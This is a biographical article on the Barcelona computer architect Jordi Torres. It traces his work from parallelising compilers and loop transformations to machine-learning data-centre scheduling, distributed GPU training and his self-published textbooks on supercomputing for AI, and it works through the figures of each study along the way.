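# Jordi Torres: computer architect, teacher and popular writer on AI and supercomputing

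## Education and doctorate in parallel computing, before 2005

Jordi Torres Viñals (Barcelona, 1964) is a computer scientist who works on supercomputers and, for roughly the last decade, on their use in artificial intelligence. He is a full professor of computer architecture at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC), the public technical university in Barcelona, and a senior researcher at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), Spain's national supercomputing centre. He also advises the BSC's leadership on high-performance computing (HPC) for AI. HPC is the use of supercomputers and the engineering that makes programs run fast on them.

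Torres lists these posts in *About The Author*, and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's staff profile, *Jordi Torres*, matches his list. His second surname, Viñals, comes from *Jordi Torres Viñals*, a profile by the CCCB, Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture, and helps distinguish him from others called Jordi Torres. Torres is the main source for his student years. The fullest account is an epilogue he wrote about three decades later for a textbook on supercomputing for AI.

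### Supercomputers, GPUs and neural networks

The first computers ran a program one instruction at a time. A supercomputer gets most of its speed from parallelism, which means splitting a computation into parts and running them at the same time. Badia (2025) explains in *Models de programació per computació distribuïda* that a modern supercomputer is usually a cluster, a large number of powerful computers, called nodes, connected by a very fast network. Engineers measure its speed in flops, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it can do per second. A gigaflops is a billion operations per second, and a teraflops is a thousand billion.

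A GPU is a chip that manufacturers first built for graphics. Drawing an image means doing the same small calculation for millions of points, so a GPU has many simple arithmetic units that work on different numbers at once. Neural networks need much the same kind of computation. Torres described them to Rada (2024) in *Tenemos que pensar en cómo controlar la IA porque es muy potente*, an interview for the Spanish science news agency SINC. An artificial neuron adds up its inputs, giving each a different weight, and a further step turns the sum into an output of 0 or 1. The 0 or 1 output is a simplification, since most present-day networks use graded outputs. A network is millions of these neurons, and computing them comes down to multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers.

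Training is the search for good weights, without anyone writing a rule for each case. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a lot of data. Torres told Rada that the good mathematical ideas already existed in the 1980s, but no machine could run them in a reasonable time.

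### From the FIB to the CEPBA

Torres studied at the Facultat d'Informàtica de Barcelona (FIB), the UPC's computing school. According to the UPC Department of Computer Architecture's *History*, a group of lecturers under Tomas Lang began teaching computer architecture there in 1978 and became the core of the department, which took its present form in 1987. In *Epilogue*, Torres recalls that he knew from the beginning that he wanted to join the department. As a student he began to collaborate with Jesús Labarta's research group, and soon afterwards he started a doctorate under Eduard Ayguadé. According to a CV on the Universidad de Zaragoza's website, Labarta has held a chair at the UPC since 1991, and his research ranges from the design of machines with several processors to parallelising compilers, which rewrite sequential programs as parallel ones.

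Torres did his doctoral work at the European Center for Parallelism of Barcelona (CEPBA), which Mateo Valero led. According to the official history of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, the CEPBA was a UPC centre that brought computer architects together with five other departments, including nuclear engineering, structural engineering and applied physics, whose calculations were too heavy for ordinary computers. The computer architects supplied knowledge of numerical routines, operating systems and hardware. Spanish and Catalan research agencies sponsored the centre.

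Sources disagree about when the centre opened. The department's history gives October 1991, with Valero as first director and Labarta as his successor in 1995, and the BSC's history also gives 1991. Valero gives 1985 in Barcelona City Council's *Mateo Valero "The BSC is a leading infraestructura that promotes and multiplies..."* (2025), an interview in which he recalls asking the then minister of industry for 10 million pesetas to set the centre up. He may have been dating the request rather than the opening. 1991 is the better date because two institutional records and Badia's account of the hardware support it, while 1985 rests on one recollection forty years later.

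She describes two machines that the CEPBA installed in 1991, both with names from ancient Egypt. KEOPS was a Connection Machine 2 with 2,048 very simple processors that all performed the same operation on different data (a GPU works on a similar principle). KEFREN, made by Convex, had only eight processors, but they were vector processors, each able to apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. KEFREN was rated faster, at 0.8 gigaflops against 0.64 for KEOPS, which shows that the number of processors is a poor guide to speed.

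Valero told the council that the CEPBA's machines were about 100 times slower than the BSC's first supercomputer, MareNostrum 1. Badia's figures imply a far wider gap. She puts MareNostrum 1 at 42.3 teraflops, more than 50,000 times the speed of KEFREN and about 1,300 times that of KARNAK, which the CEPBA acquired in 1997.

### Turning sequential programs into parallel ones

Hardware like this was of little use to a scientist whose program was written to run one step at a time on one processor. Somebody had to find the parts that could run at the same time. Doing this by hand is slow and error-prone, so researchers tried to automate it in the compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. The compiler has to find those parts and make sure the rewritten program still gives the right answer.

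Most of the effort goes into loops, because numerical programs spend most of their time there. Take a loop that runs from i = 1 to 1,000 and does this at each step:

`A(i) = B(i) + C(i)`

No step uses the result of any other. Ten processors can take a hundred steps each, in any order, and the answer comes out the same. Now change the line slightly:

`A(i) = A(i-1) + B(i)`

This is a running total, and each step needs the result of the last one. A processor that starts at step 501 needs A(500), which has not been computed yet. Other methods can compute running totals in parallel, but a compiler can use them only if it recognises that the loop computes a running total.

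In these two cases the compiler can tell whether two steps touch the same element by comparing the indices, but often it can't. If the line is `A(K(i)) = A(i) + B(i)` and the program reads the values of K from a file, the answer depends on data that isn't available during compilation. The compiler has to assume that the steps conflict and leave the loop sequential.

Caution of this kind is expensive, and Amdahl's law says how expensive. The law takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument in 1967. Speedup is the time a task takes on one processor divided by the time it takes on several. Suppose that the task takes one unit of time on one processor, and that a fraction p of that work can run in parallel. With n processors the parallel part shrinks to p/n, while the rest, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The speedup is therefore

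S = 1/((1 − p) + p/n)

With p = 0.95 and n = 100, the denominator is 0.05 + 0.0095 = 0.0595, and S is about 17, so a hundred processors run the program about seventeen times faster than one. Eight processors would give a speedup of about 6, and 2,048 would give 19.8. The speedup can't exceed 20 with any number of processors, because a twentieth of the work must still run sequentially. If p is 0.99, a hundred processors give a speedup of about 50.

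So how well the compiler finds parallel loops can matter more than extra hardware, since every loop it leaves sequential adds to 1 − p. The formula is only a rough guide, and it is too optimistic because it leaves out the time processors spend exchanging data. It also assumes a fixed problem size, but people with bigger machines tend to run bigger problems, in which the parallel share is often larger.

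### Illinois and the Cedar machine, 1992

In 1992, during his doctorate, Torres went to the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign at the invitation of David Padua, associate director of its Center for Supercomputing Research and Development. Padua's work was already a major reference in Torres's field. This account comes from Torres's epilogue.

The centre had built an experimental supercomputer called Cedar to try out new hardware and software for extracting parallelism from sequential programs. Cedar had shared memory, so its processors could all read and write a common store. With distributed memory, each processor has its own store and must get any other data it needs from the other processors. Shared memory makes compiling easier, because the compiler has to order the steps but doesn't have to decide where to store each number.

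Torres joined the group working on parallel compilation. He worked on a benchmarking project on *Numerical Recipes* under Rudolf Eigenmann, who led the compilation subgroup. *Numerical Recipes* is a widely used textbook that comes with program code for standard tasks such as solving equations and fitting curves. Its routines are suitable for benchmarking because they were written to be clear and correct, with no particular parallel machine in mind. Running them through a parallelising compiler shows which loops the compiler can and cannot parallelise, and how much time the parallelised loops save on a real machine.

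A photograph Torres took that year shows flat ribbon cables, prototype circuit boards and improvised cooling fans. He writes that he came away with a much deeper understanding of how architecture, compilers and performance affect one another, and with the conviction that innovation tends to happen where theory meets experimental engineering. He wrote this later, as a senior professor, in a book that argues for much the same outlook, so it is better evidence of what the stay came to mean to him than of what he thought in 1992. The first lesson does fit the technical problem, because a rewritten loop can be correct and parallel and still run slowly if the machine spends its time moving data.

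### An early paper on loop transformations

The following year, Torres, Ayguadé, Labarta and Valero also addressed the movement of data in *Align and Distribute-based Linear Loop Transformations* (1993), which combined the two techniques named in its title. Torres's coauthors included his supervisor, the leader of his first research group and the head of the CEPBA.

A loop transformation changes the order in which a loop does its steps. Suppose that each entry in a grid is the sum of the entry above it and the entry to its left:

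`A(i,j) = A(i-1,j) + A(i,j-1)`

Nothing here can run in parallel if the entries are computed row by row, because each row depends on the row above and each entry depends on the one before it in its row. But the entries along a diagonal, where i + j is constant, depend only on entries from the previous diagonal, so processors can compute a whole diagonal at once. To allow this, the compiler replaces the coordinates (i, j) with (i + j, j) and makes the outer loop run over i + j. The word "linear" refers to this change of coordinates, which is a linear map that a small matrix can describe.

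The matrix also makes it possible to check that the new order is safe. If an arrow runs from each step to any step that uses its result, the arrows are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the old coordinates, and (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the new ones. Both new arrows move the outer loop forward by one, so no two steps on the same diagonal depend on each other. A 1,000 by 1,000 grid becomes a sequence of 1,999 diagonals instead of a million single steps.

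"Align" and "distribute" concern the placement of data on a machine with distributed memory. To distribute an array is to deal out its pieces among the processors, for instance in blocks of columns. To align two arrays is to place them relative to each other so that numbers which meet in a calculation sit in the same memory. Consider

`A(i,j) = A(i-1,j) + B(i,j+1)`

Each column of A depends only on itself and on the next column of B. If the processors hold A by columns, and B is shifted one column so that B(i,j+1) is stored with A(i,j), each processor can work down its own columns without sending messages. If they hold A by rows, a processor has to wait for values from the processor holding the row above. The best order for the steps therefore depends on where the data are stored, and the 1993 title suggests transformations that start from that placement.

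Compilers of the period mostly did this less systematically. They applied a series of separate rewritings, such as swapping two loops or splitting one, and the results were often disappointing on machines with very many processors. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2025. The bibliography *Eduard Ayguadé* lists a paper from that year by Torres's former supervisor on using ChatGPT to parallelise "DOACROSS" loops, whose steps depend on one another but can still partly overlap.

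### Academic posts and the years before the BSC

*Jordi Torres*, his entry in the staff directory The Org, lists a master's degree and a doctorate in computer science from the UPC, and posts there including assistant professor, vice-dean of institutional relations and full professor. Torres says he has taught at the university for more than three decades, which puts his start in the mid-1990s at the latest.

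The CEPBA grew around him in those years. From 1995 to 2000 it coordinated its computing services with those of CESCA, Catalonia's other supercomputing centre. Its 1997 machine, KARNAK, had 64 processors that shared 12 gigabytes of memory, much as Cedar's processors had shared theirs. In 2000 the CEPBA and IBM agreed to set up a joint research institute for an initial four years.

Torres says he spent many years in this period working on the foundations of supercomputing. Machine learning became part of his work in the early 2000s, when his colleague Ricard Gavaldà encouraged him to combine it with supercomputing. In 2004 the Spanish and Catalan governments and the UPC set out to create a national supercomputing centre in Barcelona, and Torres joined its founding team the following year.

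## Research at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, from 2005

### From the CEPBA to a national centre

The Spanish government and IBM signed the contract for the supercomputer MareNostrum 1 on 10 March 2004, a year before the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) was founded, according to the centre's *20th anniversary* (2024). Valero told Barcelona City Council that the proposal came from Madrid, where officials had money and wanted something bigger than the CEPBA. The Catalan government agreed to pay 35% and the ministry 65%. They closed the deal hours before the Atocha train bombings, and Valero believes Barcelona would have lost the machine if they had taken one more day.

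According to the anniversary notice, the UPC created a research centre for parallel computers in 1985 that was the "seed" of the CEPBA. Valero probably had this centre in mind when he dated the CEPBA to 1985 rather than 1991.

MareNostrum 1, which ranked fourth in the world in 2004, stood in Torre Girona, a deconsecrated chapel on the edge of the UPC campus. According to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *BSC News*, the centre's governing board first met on 11 April 2005 and appointed Valero director. The centre advertised for researchers in computing, life sciences and earth sciences the same day. Its staff grew from 65 to more than 1,300 in its first twenty years, according to Barcelona City Council's interview with Valero. Labarta and Ayguadé, who had guided Torres's first research, later headed the computer science department.

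According to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Torres was a member of the founding team and became a research manager in that department. Torres adds that he created and led a research group in the early years and helped set the centre's research directions. Neither account names the group or describes any specific decision he made, so his publications are better evidence of what he worked on.

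By 2007 he had moved from speeding up single programs to managing many machines. He and his colleagues wrote about keeping online shops working under overload, and about running web services and long calculations on the same servers. Rankless, a website that compiles citation counts, lists 63 of his 127 papers under cloud computing and resource management. These counts are approximate because the site's list includes papers by another Jordi Torres, on the parasites of wolves and small mammals.

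The group he founded probably later became Emerging Technologies for Artificial Intelligence. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's page on that group gives its main aim as "intelligent resource management policies", software rules that decide which job runs on which machine. The objectives listed there match, word for word, those of a research line called *Deep-Learning and HPC*, for which Torres is the contact. The group's name is very unlikely to date from 2005, because he took up deep learning only in the following decade.

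### Machine learning to run a data centre

In 2006 Torres and Gavaldà, an expert in machine learning and data mining, began supervising doctoral theses together. Their students included Nicolas Poggi and Josep Lluís Berral. Torres later described the aim as using supercomputers to support and accelerate machine learning. The best-documented work with Berral instead uses machine learning to run the computers. Both students co-wrote a poster with Torres, Carrera and colleagues (2008) for a conference on autonomic computing, the study of computer systems that manage themselves.

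Berral, Goiri and colleagues set out the approach in *Towards energy-aware scheduling in data centers using machine learning* (2010). A server uses a lot of electricity even when idle, and switching off an idle test machine saved more than 200 watts. A data centre can therefore save energy by packing its jobs onto few machines and switching off the others, but jobs packed too tightly slow down and miss their deadlines. Switching a machine back on takes about a minute.

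They measured the harm to users with a satisfaction score. A job that finishes within its expected time scores 100, and one that takes longer scores

S = 100 × (1 − (actual time − expected time)/expected time)

with a minimum of 0. A job that should take ten hours and takes twelve scores 80, and one that takes twenty hours or more scores 0.

Before moving a job, the scheduler needs to know how the move would affect this score and the electricity used. It can't know either in advance, so the team trained three models on records of earlier runs:

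- One predicts how busy a machine's processors will be, mostly from the processor use of each job on it. This is a linear regression, a weighted sum of the inputs.
- Another predicts the machine's power consumption. Power doesn't rise in a straight line with processor use, so this model divides the cases into ranges and fits a separate straight line to each.
- The last predicts how well a job will meet its deadline, from the time it has already run, the processor time that the jobs on the machine are using and the machine's capacity.

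The scheduler tries to empty machines that have fewer than four jobs. For each job on such a machine, it predicts the total power and the deadline scores after a move to each other machine with enough free processor time and memory. Among the moves that reduce power, it picks the one with the best predicted scores. It carries out the moves only if it can find a new place for every job on the machine, because a machine with any jobs left has to stay on. The method is greedy, meaning it takes the best move available at each step and may miss a better overall arrangement.

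A separate rule turns machines on and off. In the main tests, the data centre could start turning machines off when fewer than 30% of those switched on had work, and had to turn more on when more than 60% did. More aggressive settings saved more electricity but made more jobs late.

The team tested this in a simulated data centre of 400 identical machines, with a power model based on measurements of one real computer. One workload was a week of jobs from Grid5000, a research computing grid, in October 2007. A second imitated web services, using traffic patterns from the search engine Ask.com, and a third combined the two. The table compares the learned scheduler with round robin, which spreads jobs evenly over the machines, and with dynamic backfilling, which packs and moves jobs based on users' estimates of the processor time they need. The paper gives the energy totals in kilowatts, but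 their size fits kilowatt-hours over a week.

| Workload | Round robin | Dynamic backfilling | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: energy | 1,697 kWh | 1,119 kWh | 1,575 kWh |
| Grid: satisfaction | 86.0 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Web services: energy | 19,762 kWh | 16,229 kWh | 13,674 kWh |
| Web services: satisfaction | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mixed: energy | 19,714 kWh | 16,214 kWh | 15,110 kWh |
| Mixed: satisfaction | 94.2 | 99.6 | 98.6 |

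On the mixed workload, machine learning used about 7% less energy than dynamic backfilling and lost about one point of satisfaction. Berral and colleagues reported a saving of "about 10%", which is more than their figures support. Machine learning saved 23% compared with round robin, but dynamic backfilling saved 18% without any learning, so most of the benefit comes from packing jobs together and switching machines off.

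Whether prediction helps depends on how accurate the users' estimates are. Grid users had estimated their needs accurately, and for their jobs the learned scheduler used 41% more energy than dynamic backfilling. It was too cautious, because every time it got a deadline score wrong, it had predicted that an on-time job would be late. The load on the web services rises and falls over the day, so a fixed estimate was far too high for long periods. The learned scheduler could adjust to the load, and it used 16% less energy with no loss of satisfaction.

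These savings were simulated, and the simulation left out some overheads, such as that of moving a job between machines. Processor time was the only resource the models predicted. The team called the work a proof of concept. Berral, Gavaldà and Torres (2011) developed it in *Adaptive scheduling on power-aware managed data-centers using machine learning*, which added revenue from completed jobs to the balance between service quality and power. Berral finished his doctorate in 2013, and the three published a version for several data centres that year.

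### The turn to deep learning

Torres has given two dates for his introduction to deep learning. In *Supercomputing, The heart of Deep Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he writes that in September 2013 Jordi Nin, a colleague in his department, led him to a paper by Google researchers on a neural network they had trained on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores (the parts of a processor that carry out a program's instructions). In his later epilogue, he writes that Nin's encouragement led him to deep learning for the first time in 2014. The 2019 account is more specific and was written closer to the events. The later date may come from June 2014, when he announced on his blog that the BSC was starting to work on deep learning.

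The Google paper would have appealed to Torres because MareNostrum 3, the BSC's main machine at the time, had 48,896 cores, three times as many as Google had used. He then found that a University of Toronto team had used a network trained on GPUs to win the 2012 ImageNet competition in recognising objects in photographs. The BSC also had GPUs in MinoTauro, a cluster of 128 nodes with two GPUs each, which it had used for scientific calculations since September 2011.

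Torres still had to learn the subject, so he took a course on neural networks at a summer school in 2015 and attended another summer school in Cádiz in 2016, where he was one of the older participants. By then he was also supervising work in the field, including Yagües Gomà's (2016) master's thesis, *Image Recognition with Deep Learning Techniques and TensorFlow*. That year he began to co-supervise doctoral theses with Xavier Giró-i-Nieto of the UPC. IBM and the BSC ran a joint Deep Learning Center from 2016 to 2019, according to the BSC's *IBM-BSC*.

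### How several machines train one network

Training a large network on one machine could take days or weeks. Distributed training divides the work among many processors, and one way to do this is to divide the network itself, so that each GPU computes some of the layers. This is model parallelism, and it suits networks that are too big for one GPU's memory. Data parallelism divides the examples instead:

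1. Every GPU receives a full copy of the network, with the same weights.
2. Each GPU takes a different batch of examples, runs them through its copy and measures the error.
3. Each GPU works backwards through the network to find, for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. These numbers are the gradient.
4. The GPUs send their gradients to a parameter server, a program that holds the master copy of the weights.
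5. The server adjusts the weights, sends them back, and the cycle starts again.

If the server waits for all N gradients, g₁ to g_N, it averages them and takes one small step:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + … + g_N)/N

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With four GPUs processing 32 images each, this is in principle the same step that a single GPU would take after processing all 128. In this method, called synchronous training, every GPU has to wait for the slowest one, which is its weakness.

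In asynchronous training, the server updates the weights whenever a gradient arrives, so workers don't wait for each other. The gradients go stale, though, because other workers' updates change the weights while each worker is computing. With eight workers, a gradient is seven updates out of date on average.

### Thirty-two GPUs and a loss of accuracy

Campos, Sastre and colleagues (2017) tried a compromise between synchronous and asynchronous training in *Distributed training strategies for a computer vision deep learning algorithm*. Víctor Campos, the first of its six authors, was a doctoral student supervised by Giró-i-Nieto and Torres, the last author. Each node in their cluster had four GPUs, which averaged their gradients synchronously because this is quick inside one machine. Each node then sent a single average to the parameter servers, which updated the weights asynchronously. This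 cut the traffic between machines to a quarter of what the four GPUs would have sent separately.

Sastre Cabot (2017) records in his thesis, *Scalability study of Deep Learning algorithms in high performance computer infrastructures*, that the cluster was MinoTauro, which by then had newer GPUs. The network was ResNet50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers and about 25 million weights. It had to match more than 1.2 million Flickr photographs to 1,200 adjective-noun pairs, such as "happy baby" and "crying baby". The pairs were assigned automatically from information attached to the photographs, so some were wrong.

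| Nodes (GPUs) | Images per second | Speedup in images per second | Training time | Speedup in training time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (4) | 124 | 1.00 | 106.4 h | 1.00 | 22.8% |
| 2 (8) | 196 | 1.58 | 62.8 h | 1.69 | 21.7% |
| 4 (16) | 383 | 3.09 | 38.0 h | 2.80 | 20.2% |
| 8 (32) | 809 | 6.52 | 22.5 h | 4.73 | 21.7% |

Efficiency is the speedup divided by the number of nodes, so a perfect score is 1. Eight nodes had an efficiency of 0.82 in processing images but only 0.59 in the time needed to finish training. Stale gradients account for much of the gap, because they made each update less useful and the network needed more updates. Multiplying processing speed by training time gives about 66 million images processed on eight nodes, compared with 48 million on one.

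The accuracy figures are well above chance, since random guessing among 1,200 pairs would be right less than 0.1% of the time. All the distributed versions were less accurate than the single node, which Campos and colleagues also blamed on stale gradients. Accuracy didn't fall steadily as nodes were added, though. Four nodes gave the worst result, and eight did as well as two. A researcher who wants to try an idea may well accept losing one percentage point of accuracy to get an answer in under a day instead of four and a half days.

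They also tested where to put the parameter servers, which don't need GPUs. Giving three servers their own nodes, in addition to four working nodes, raised the speed by only 6% over running everything on four, so it was better to let the servers share machines with the workers. They concluded that clusters of dozens of nodes would probably need a different method from the mixed one.

Training on 32 GPUs is small-scale by 2026 standards. The GPU section of MareNostrum 5 has 1,120 nodes, according to ESA PhiLabNET Spain's *BSC AI Factory*. Developers of the largest language models train on tens of thousands of GPUs, combining data parallelism with several ways of splitting the network across them.

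### Skip RNN and the doctoral students

Campos's next project with his supervisors was about reducing the computation itself. UPC's *Deep learning* project page lists *Skip RNN* (2017) as the work of Campos, Brendan Jou, Giró-i-Nieto, Torres and Shih-Fu Chang. A recurrent neural network, or RNN, processes a sequence such as a sentence or a video one item at a time. It normally recomputes its state, a summary of what it has processed so far, after every item, even when the new item adds nothing. Skip RNN learns which items to ignore.

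The method adds a gate, u, which is either 1 or 0 at each step t:

new state = u(t) × updated state + (1 − u(t)) × old state

When the gate is 1, the network reads the item and updates its state as usual. When it is 0, the old state carries over and the network can skip the calculation. To set the gate, the network keeps a running score between 0 and 1 and rounds it. After each update, it computes an increment from its state. If the increment is 0.2, the score is 0.2 at the next item and 0.4 at the one after. Both round down to 0, so the network skips those items. At the third item the score reaches 0.6, which rounds up to 1, and the network reads again. The increment depends only on the state, which doesn't change during a skip, so the network can compute in advance how many items to skip.

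Rounding makes training difficult because a slight change in the score usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to improve the network. The researchers therefore ignored the rounding step when computing gradients. They could also add a small penalty for each update, to train the network to skip more of them.

In one test, the network processed images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time, with 784 pixels per image. It learned to skip about half the pixels without losing accuracy, and did better than networks that skipped half at random. Skipping doesn't always reduce running time as much as it reduces arithmetic, because a GPU usually processes many sequences together and they don't all skip at the same moment.

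Torres was one of two supervisors and the fourth of five authors. The paper's aim fits his background in making computations more efficient, but the author list doesn't show which ideas were his. Campos deserves the main credit for the method, since the student listed first on such a paper has usually done most of the work.

The other theses he co-supervised with Giró-i-Nieto were further from supercomputing. Amanda Duarte worked on sign language and was the first author of *How2Sign* (2021), a large collection of American Sign Language videos with matching data for training translation systems. Míriam Bellver, also an author of the 2017 study of distributed training, worked on picking out objects in videos from descriptions in words. Torres says this period helped shift research at the BSC towards AI.

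### The orchestration group and its European projects

Torres now belongs to a group of UPC and BSC researchers called Computing Resources Orchestration and Management for AI (CROMAI). His former student Berral leads it, according to the CCCB's *Josep Lluís Berral*. Orchestration means deciding automatically where and when programs run. One of the group's stated aims is to minimise energy consumption, which Berral and Torres also sought to do in 2010.

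His BSC profile links him to three European projects. The longest, INCISIVE, ran from 2020 to 2024 and built AI tools for interpreting scans of breast, colorectal, lung and prostate cancer. CORDIS's *Transforming cancer care with AI and Big Data*, a European Commission summary, lists 28 AI models and more than 5.5 million anonymised images from over 11,000 people. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center reported in *BSC contributes to developing an AI tool to enhance cancer diagnosis* (2024) that its researchers built the core of the platform. They also added federated learning, a relative of data-parallel training in which each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and shares only the changes to the weights, so the scans never leave the hospital. The tools were still prototypes when the project ended and needed more testing before doctors could use them.

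SECURED and NEARDATA both ran from 2023 to 2025, according to CROMAI's *Projects*. SECURED worked on ways of using health data without exposing patients. One was multi-party computation, in which several organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. NEARDATA aimed to process data close to where they are stored, because moving very large amounts is slow and expensive. Torres had worked on a small version of that problem in 1993, when he and his colleagues matched the order of a loop to the placement of its data. It is unclear how much of the work on these projects was his own, since they involved large teams and the BSC describes its contribution collectively.

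*Mind the Memory Gap* (2025), which Torres wrote with Berral and others, also deals with data movement. It examines what slows GPUs down when a large language model answers many requests at once, and finds that the GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

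## Courses and textbooks on AI and supercomputing, 2016 to 2026

### The HPC4AI master's course

Torres also teaches students to work out why a GPU is idle in his course High Performance Computing for Artificial Intelligence (HPC4AI), an optional three-credit master's subject at the FIB. UPC's 2026 course guide, *Computació d'Altes Prestacions per a la Intel·ligència Artificial*, sets two hours of theory, two of laboratory work and 7.1 of independent study a week. The separate activities total about 75 hours, so at that rate the course lasts about seven weeks.

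Students first learn what a supercomputer consists of and how to use SLURM, a program that queues users' jobs and assigns processors to them. They then learn the basics of neural networks, how to train them on several GPUs and how to measure the results. They do the practical work on MareNostrum 5. They need some Python and Linux, but no experience with supercomputers. Torres writes in *The Path Behind This Book*, the epilogue to his latest textbook, that the material grew out of assignments he had revised for successive MareNostrums, and that the FIB then invited him to launch a course under this name.

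Five laboratory assignments count for 60% of the grade, attendance and participation for 20%, and a final presentation for 20%. Torres picks some students at random to explain their early assignments, and in the last session every student presents one of the final two assignments. These explanations matter because students may use AI tools to write their code. Torres marks how well students set up an experiment, choose measurements and interpret them.

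Torres explains in his *Preface* to the textbook that AI tools have made programs very easy to write, but running them still takes memory, electricity and time spent moving data. He adds that performance and efficiency "cannot be generated". That is too strong, since an AI agent can also launch a job, read the timings and change the settings. Somebody still has to decide whether the result is worth the resources it uses, and the course gives students practice in making that decision.

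### WATCH THIS SPACE and the earlier textbooks

Torres started his own imprint, WATCH THIS SPACE, in 2016 because he couldn't find complete, well-organised books for his advanced courses, as he explains in *About WATCH THIS SPACE (Barcelona)*. As author and publisher, he controls the text and its distribution and can put the books on his website for free. He updates some, archives others and withdraws those that are too dated.

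Torres's *Hello World en TensorFlow* (2016) introduced beginners to TensorFlow, Google's software library for building neural networks. He wrote *Deep Learning: Introducción práctica con Keras* (2018) for programmers who wanted to build networks with Keras, a simpler tool that works on top of TensorFlow. In 2019 Google released a second version of TensorFlow that changed how people write programs with it, and much of the older code no longer ran without changes. *Python Deep Learning* (2020) covered Keras and the new TensorFlow for similar readers. It was published by Marcombo, a technical publisher, and Torres describes his own imprint as a complement to such publishers.

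His next textbook, *Introducción al aprendizaje por refuerzo profundo* (2021), is about deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center called it the first book in Spanish on the subject in *El investigador del BSC Jordi Torres publica el primer libro en español*. The only evidence for this claim comes from the center, which is his employer. The book is for researchers new to the field, and Torres said the lack of manuals in Spain had made it hard for them to enter. It covers the elements of reinforcement learning, the basic algorithms, deep learning with the PyTorch library, and newer methods that combine the two. It ends by discussing programmers' responsibility to prevent misuse.

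Self-published books usually lack a technical publisher's editors and reviewers, so they are more likely to contain mistakes. Torres relies partly on his students to catch them, and says in his *Editorial Notes* that their comments helped him find errors in the first edition of his latest textbook.

### *Supercomputing for Artificial Intelligence*

That textbook is the eighth in the series. *Supercomputing for Artificial Intelligence* (Torres, 2025) gives August 2025 as the date of its first edition and January 2026 as the date of its second. Amazon's self-publishing service sells it, and a licence allows anyone to copy and adapt the free web edition for non-commercial purposes if they credit Torres. On the book's code page, he announced that the free edition would have to wait until a publishing agreement ended.

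The book has 17 chapters, which Torres outlines in *Book overview and Table of Contents*. Chapters 1 to 3 cover a supercomputer's hardware and software, and chapters 4 to 6 cover parallel programs, first on ordinary processors and then on GPUs. Chapters 7 to 9 introduce neural networks, chapters 10 to 12 explain how to train them on several GPUs, and chapters 13 to 15 apply these methods to large language models. The last two chapters cover general lessons and the future. Appendices teach basic Linux, C and Python. In *How to Use This Book*, Torres suggests that readers who know supercomputing can skim the first six chapters, and that those who know deep learning software can skip chapters 7 to 9.

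In the opening chapter of *Supercomputing Basics*, Torres explains why parallelism became unavoidable. Processor clocks sped up from about 60 million ticks a second in the early 1990s to nearly 5 billion by about 2010, and existing programs ran faster without changes. Heat and power consumption then ended these gains, and designers turned to using many processors at once.

Four principles recur through the book, and Torres lists them in *The Four Axes of the Book*:

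- Amortisation of overheads: a fixed cost, such as starting a job, matters less when more work follows it.
- Hardware–software co-design: speed depends on how well the software suits the machine's processors, memory and connections.
- Balanced pipelines: the slowest stage sets the pace, so a fast GPU is wasted if images reach it slowly.
- Scale must serve purpose: more GPUs are worth using only for a definite aim, such as finishing sooner.

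Fixing one slow stage of AI training usually exposes another, as Torres illustrates with a typical case in *Cross-Cutting Pattern in Supercomputing for AI*. Moving the calculations from an ordinary processor to a GPU makes data loading the slowest part. Once loading is faster and the job runs on several GPUs, the time they spend exchanging gradients limits its speed.

### An exercise with 1 to 32 GPUs

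In chapter 12 students train one network on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 GPUs of MareNostrum 5. The network is a Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. Torres, in *Parallelizing Model Training with Distributed Data Parallel*, uses synchronous data parallelism, but the GPUs average their gradients among themselves instead of going through a parameter server. Torres's results for a small and a larger set of images were:

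| GPUs | Small set: images per second | Small set: total time | Larger set: images per second | Larger set: total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 556 s | 242 | 2,350 s |
| 2 | 464 | 439 s | 475 | 1,354 s |
| 4 | 892 | 380 s | 935 | 842 s |
| 8 | 1,668 | 347 s | 1,817 | 605 s |
| 16 | 3,075 | 330 s | 3,597 | 457 s |
| 32 | 5,205 | 328 s | 6,914 | 310 s |

On the small set, 32 GPUs process images 21.7 times as fast as one GPU, but the whole run is only 1.7 times as fast. Torres explains that the run also includes starting the job, testing the network and other work that extra GPUs barely speed up. With 32 GPUs, each has only three batches of images to process.

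The first two rows are enough to estimate this fixed part. Suppose a run on n GPUs takes F + V/n seconds, where F is the fixed part and V is the work the GPUs share. Then F + V = 556 and F + V/2 = 439, which gives V = 234 and F = 322. The formula predicts 381, 351, 337 and 329 seconds for the other four runs, and all four measurements are within seven seconds of these predictions. So more than half of the one-GPU run is fixed, and by Amdahl's law no number of GPUs could make the whole run much more than 1.7 times as fast. Going from 16 GPUs to 32 saves two seconds and nearly doubles the GPU time used.

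The larger set gives the GPUs more to do, and 32 of them finish 7.6 times as fast as one. That figure is doubtful, though Torres treats it as healthy scaling. The first two rows imply that 358 seconds of the run time are fixed, but the run on 32 GPUs took 310 seconds in total, less than the same GPUs needed for the small set. More data shouldn't take less time on the same machine, so something else probably changed between the runs, such as the start-up time, and the measurement needs repeating.

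Students then choose how many GPUs to use when they want to finish as soon as possible and when GPU time is scarce. Torres suggests 8 to 16 as a reasonable compromise for the larger set. The exercise leaves out accuracy, which could change the answer. Each GPU keeps the same batch size, so 32 GPUs process 32 times as many images as one GPU would before each weight update, and the network gets far fewer updates in the same number of passes through the data.

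### AI tools in the writing

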